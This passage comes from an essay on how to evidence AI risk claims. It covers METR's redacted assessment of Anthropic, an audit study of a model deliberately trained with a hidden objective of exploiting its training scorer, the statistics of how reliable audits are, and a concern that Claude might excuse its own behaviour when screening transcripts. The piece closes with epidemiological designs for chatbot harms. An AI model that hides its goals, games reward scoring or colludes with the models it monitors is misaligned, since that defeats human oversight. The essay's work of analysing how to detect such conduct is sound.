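Outsiders often can't check the underlying evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which is right. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra also thinks companies'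 current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and would put more effort into producing new evidence than into checking those claims.

### Agreement between opponents

One way to address the concern about overlapping groups is to look for findings that both worried and sceptical people accept, since neither leaning would explain their agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration brought such people together, but their estimates of the risk by 2100 were still far apart after weeks of discussion.

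The two groups' views were much closer about the next thousand years, and both gave very bad outcomes a substantial chance. The sceptics had no obvious inclination to reach that conclusion, so their agreement is more interesting than agreement among worried people would be. But both groups had discussed the same arguments, and a flaw in those arguments could have misled everyone. The project also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together, but even the best question would have closed only a small part of the gap.

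It is less clear that Anthropic and METR lean in opposite directions. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find little risk. METR exists to look for danger, which could incline it to find some, but its ties to the companies could have the opposite effect. A better test would be to ask a critic of Anthropic and a sceptic about AI risk to write down what they expect to find, then give both full access to the same evidence.

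### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

Researchers can test auditors directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. This is a positive control, like the LDL analysis that showed Mendelian randomization could detect a real cause of heart attacks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

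Three teams found it, using techniques that included examining the model's internal workings, testing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. METR's October reviewers had even less evidence to work with, because they worked from a written report.

The experiment shows that an audit can succeed, but not how often audits do. All three teams with fuller access succeeded, but if such teams had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The teams were also all looking for the same flaw. To show with 95% confidence that auditors find at least 90% of flaws, researchers would need 29 successes in a row, ideally with 29 different flaws.

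The success rate determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 1% if they catch 90% of flaws, but only to about 6.5% if they catch 37%. Including some models without planted flaws would show how often auditors raise false alarms.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a more capable model might hide its objective better. So success rates from these experiments probably make audits look more reliable than they are.

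Anthropic's larger transcript search also had a positive control, since it found the four known incidents again. But in the second stage, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. If Claude models tend to excuse in a transcript what they would do themselves, the search could miss the behaviour it was meant to find. Finding four incidents from one partner's tests does not rule that out. Having people or another company's model review a random sample would be a useful check.

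### Harms that epidemiologists can study directly

Many of these obstacles disappear for the everyday harms of using AI. Chatbot use and depression are both common, so researchers can count them. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, propose studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution. They distinguish personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for advice, from ambient exposure, such as having an algorithm rank one's news or assess an insurance claim. Someone who never uses AI can still have a lot of ambient exposure.

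As a worked example, Parikh and colleagues propose a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. Researchers would recruit adolescents with no previous diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use over 12 months with questionnaires and app logs. They would count new depressive episodes, using a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire, and adjust for earlier mental health, social position, social media use and relationships with peers. Parikh and colleagues do not estimate the effect.

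In such a cohort, researchers could predict several biases. Adolescents who are becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot for support, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are. Confounding by education might do the reverse, because better-educated people tend to be healthier and to use AI more. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree, though teenagers may not follow the same pattern. Ambient exposure to AI would probably bias the result toward the null if its effects were similar to those of chatbot use, because the comparison group would also be exposed.

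Parikh and colleagues suggest using new regulations, or changes to a platform's safety filters, as natural experiments. Suppose a country barred people under 16 from using companion chatbots. Researchers could compare adolescents just below and just above that age, or compare the change in depression with the change in a similar country without a ban. A teenager's low mood can't affect when a law takes effect, so this would avoid the main problem with the cohort. But many teenagers might get round the ban, which would dilute any effect, and the government might restrict social media at the same time, which could exaggerate it. A trial that paid some adolescents to stop using chatbots for a few months would avoid the second problem, but it could measure only short-term effects.

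Company data alone would not be enough, because they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking only in people who buy cigarettes. Exposure is also hard to define, because a chatbot adapts to each person and one teenager's use may change what an algorithm shows their friends.

The chatbot may change during the study. A 12-month cohort could average the effects of several quite different products, and by the time the results appear, adolescents may be using another one. But if a company released an update to randomly chosen users first, researchers could use the order of release as an instrument to estimate the update's effect.
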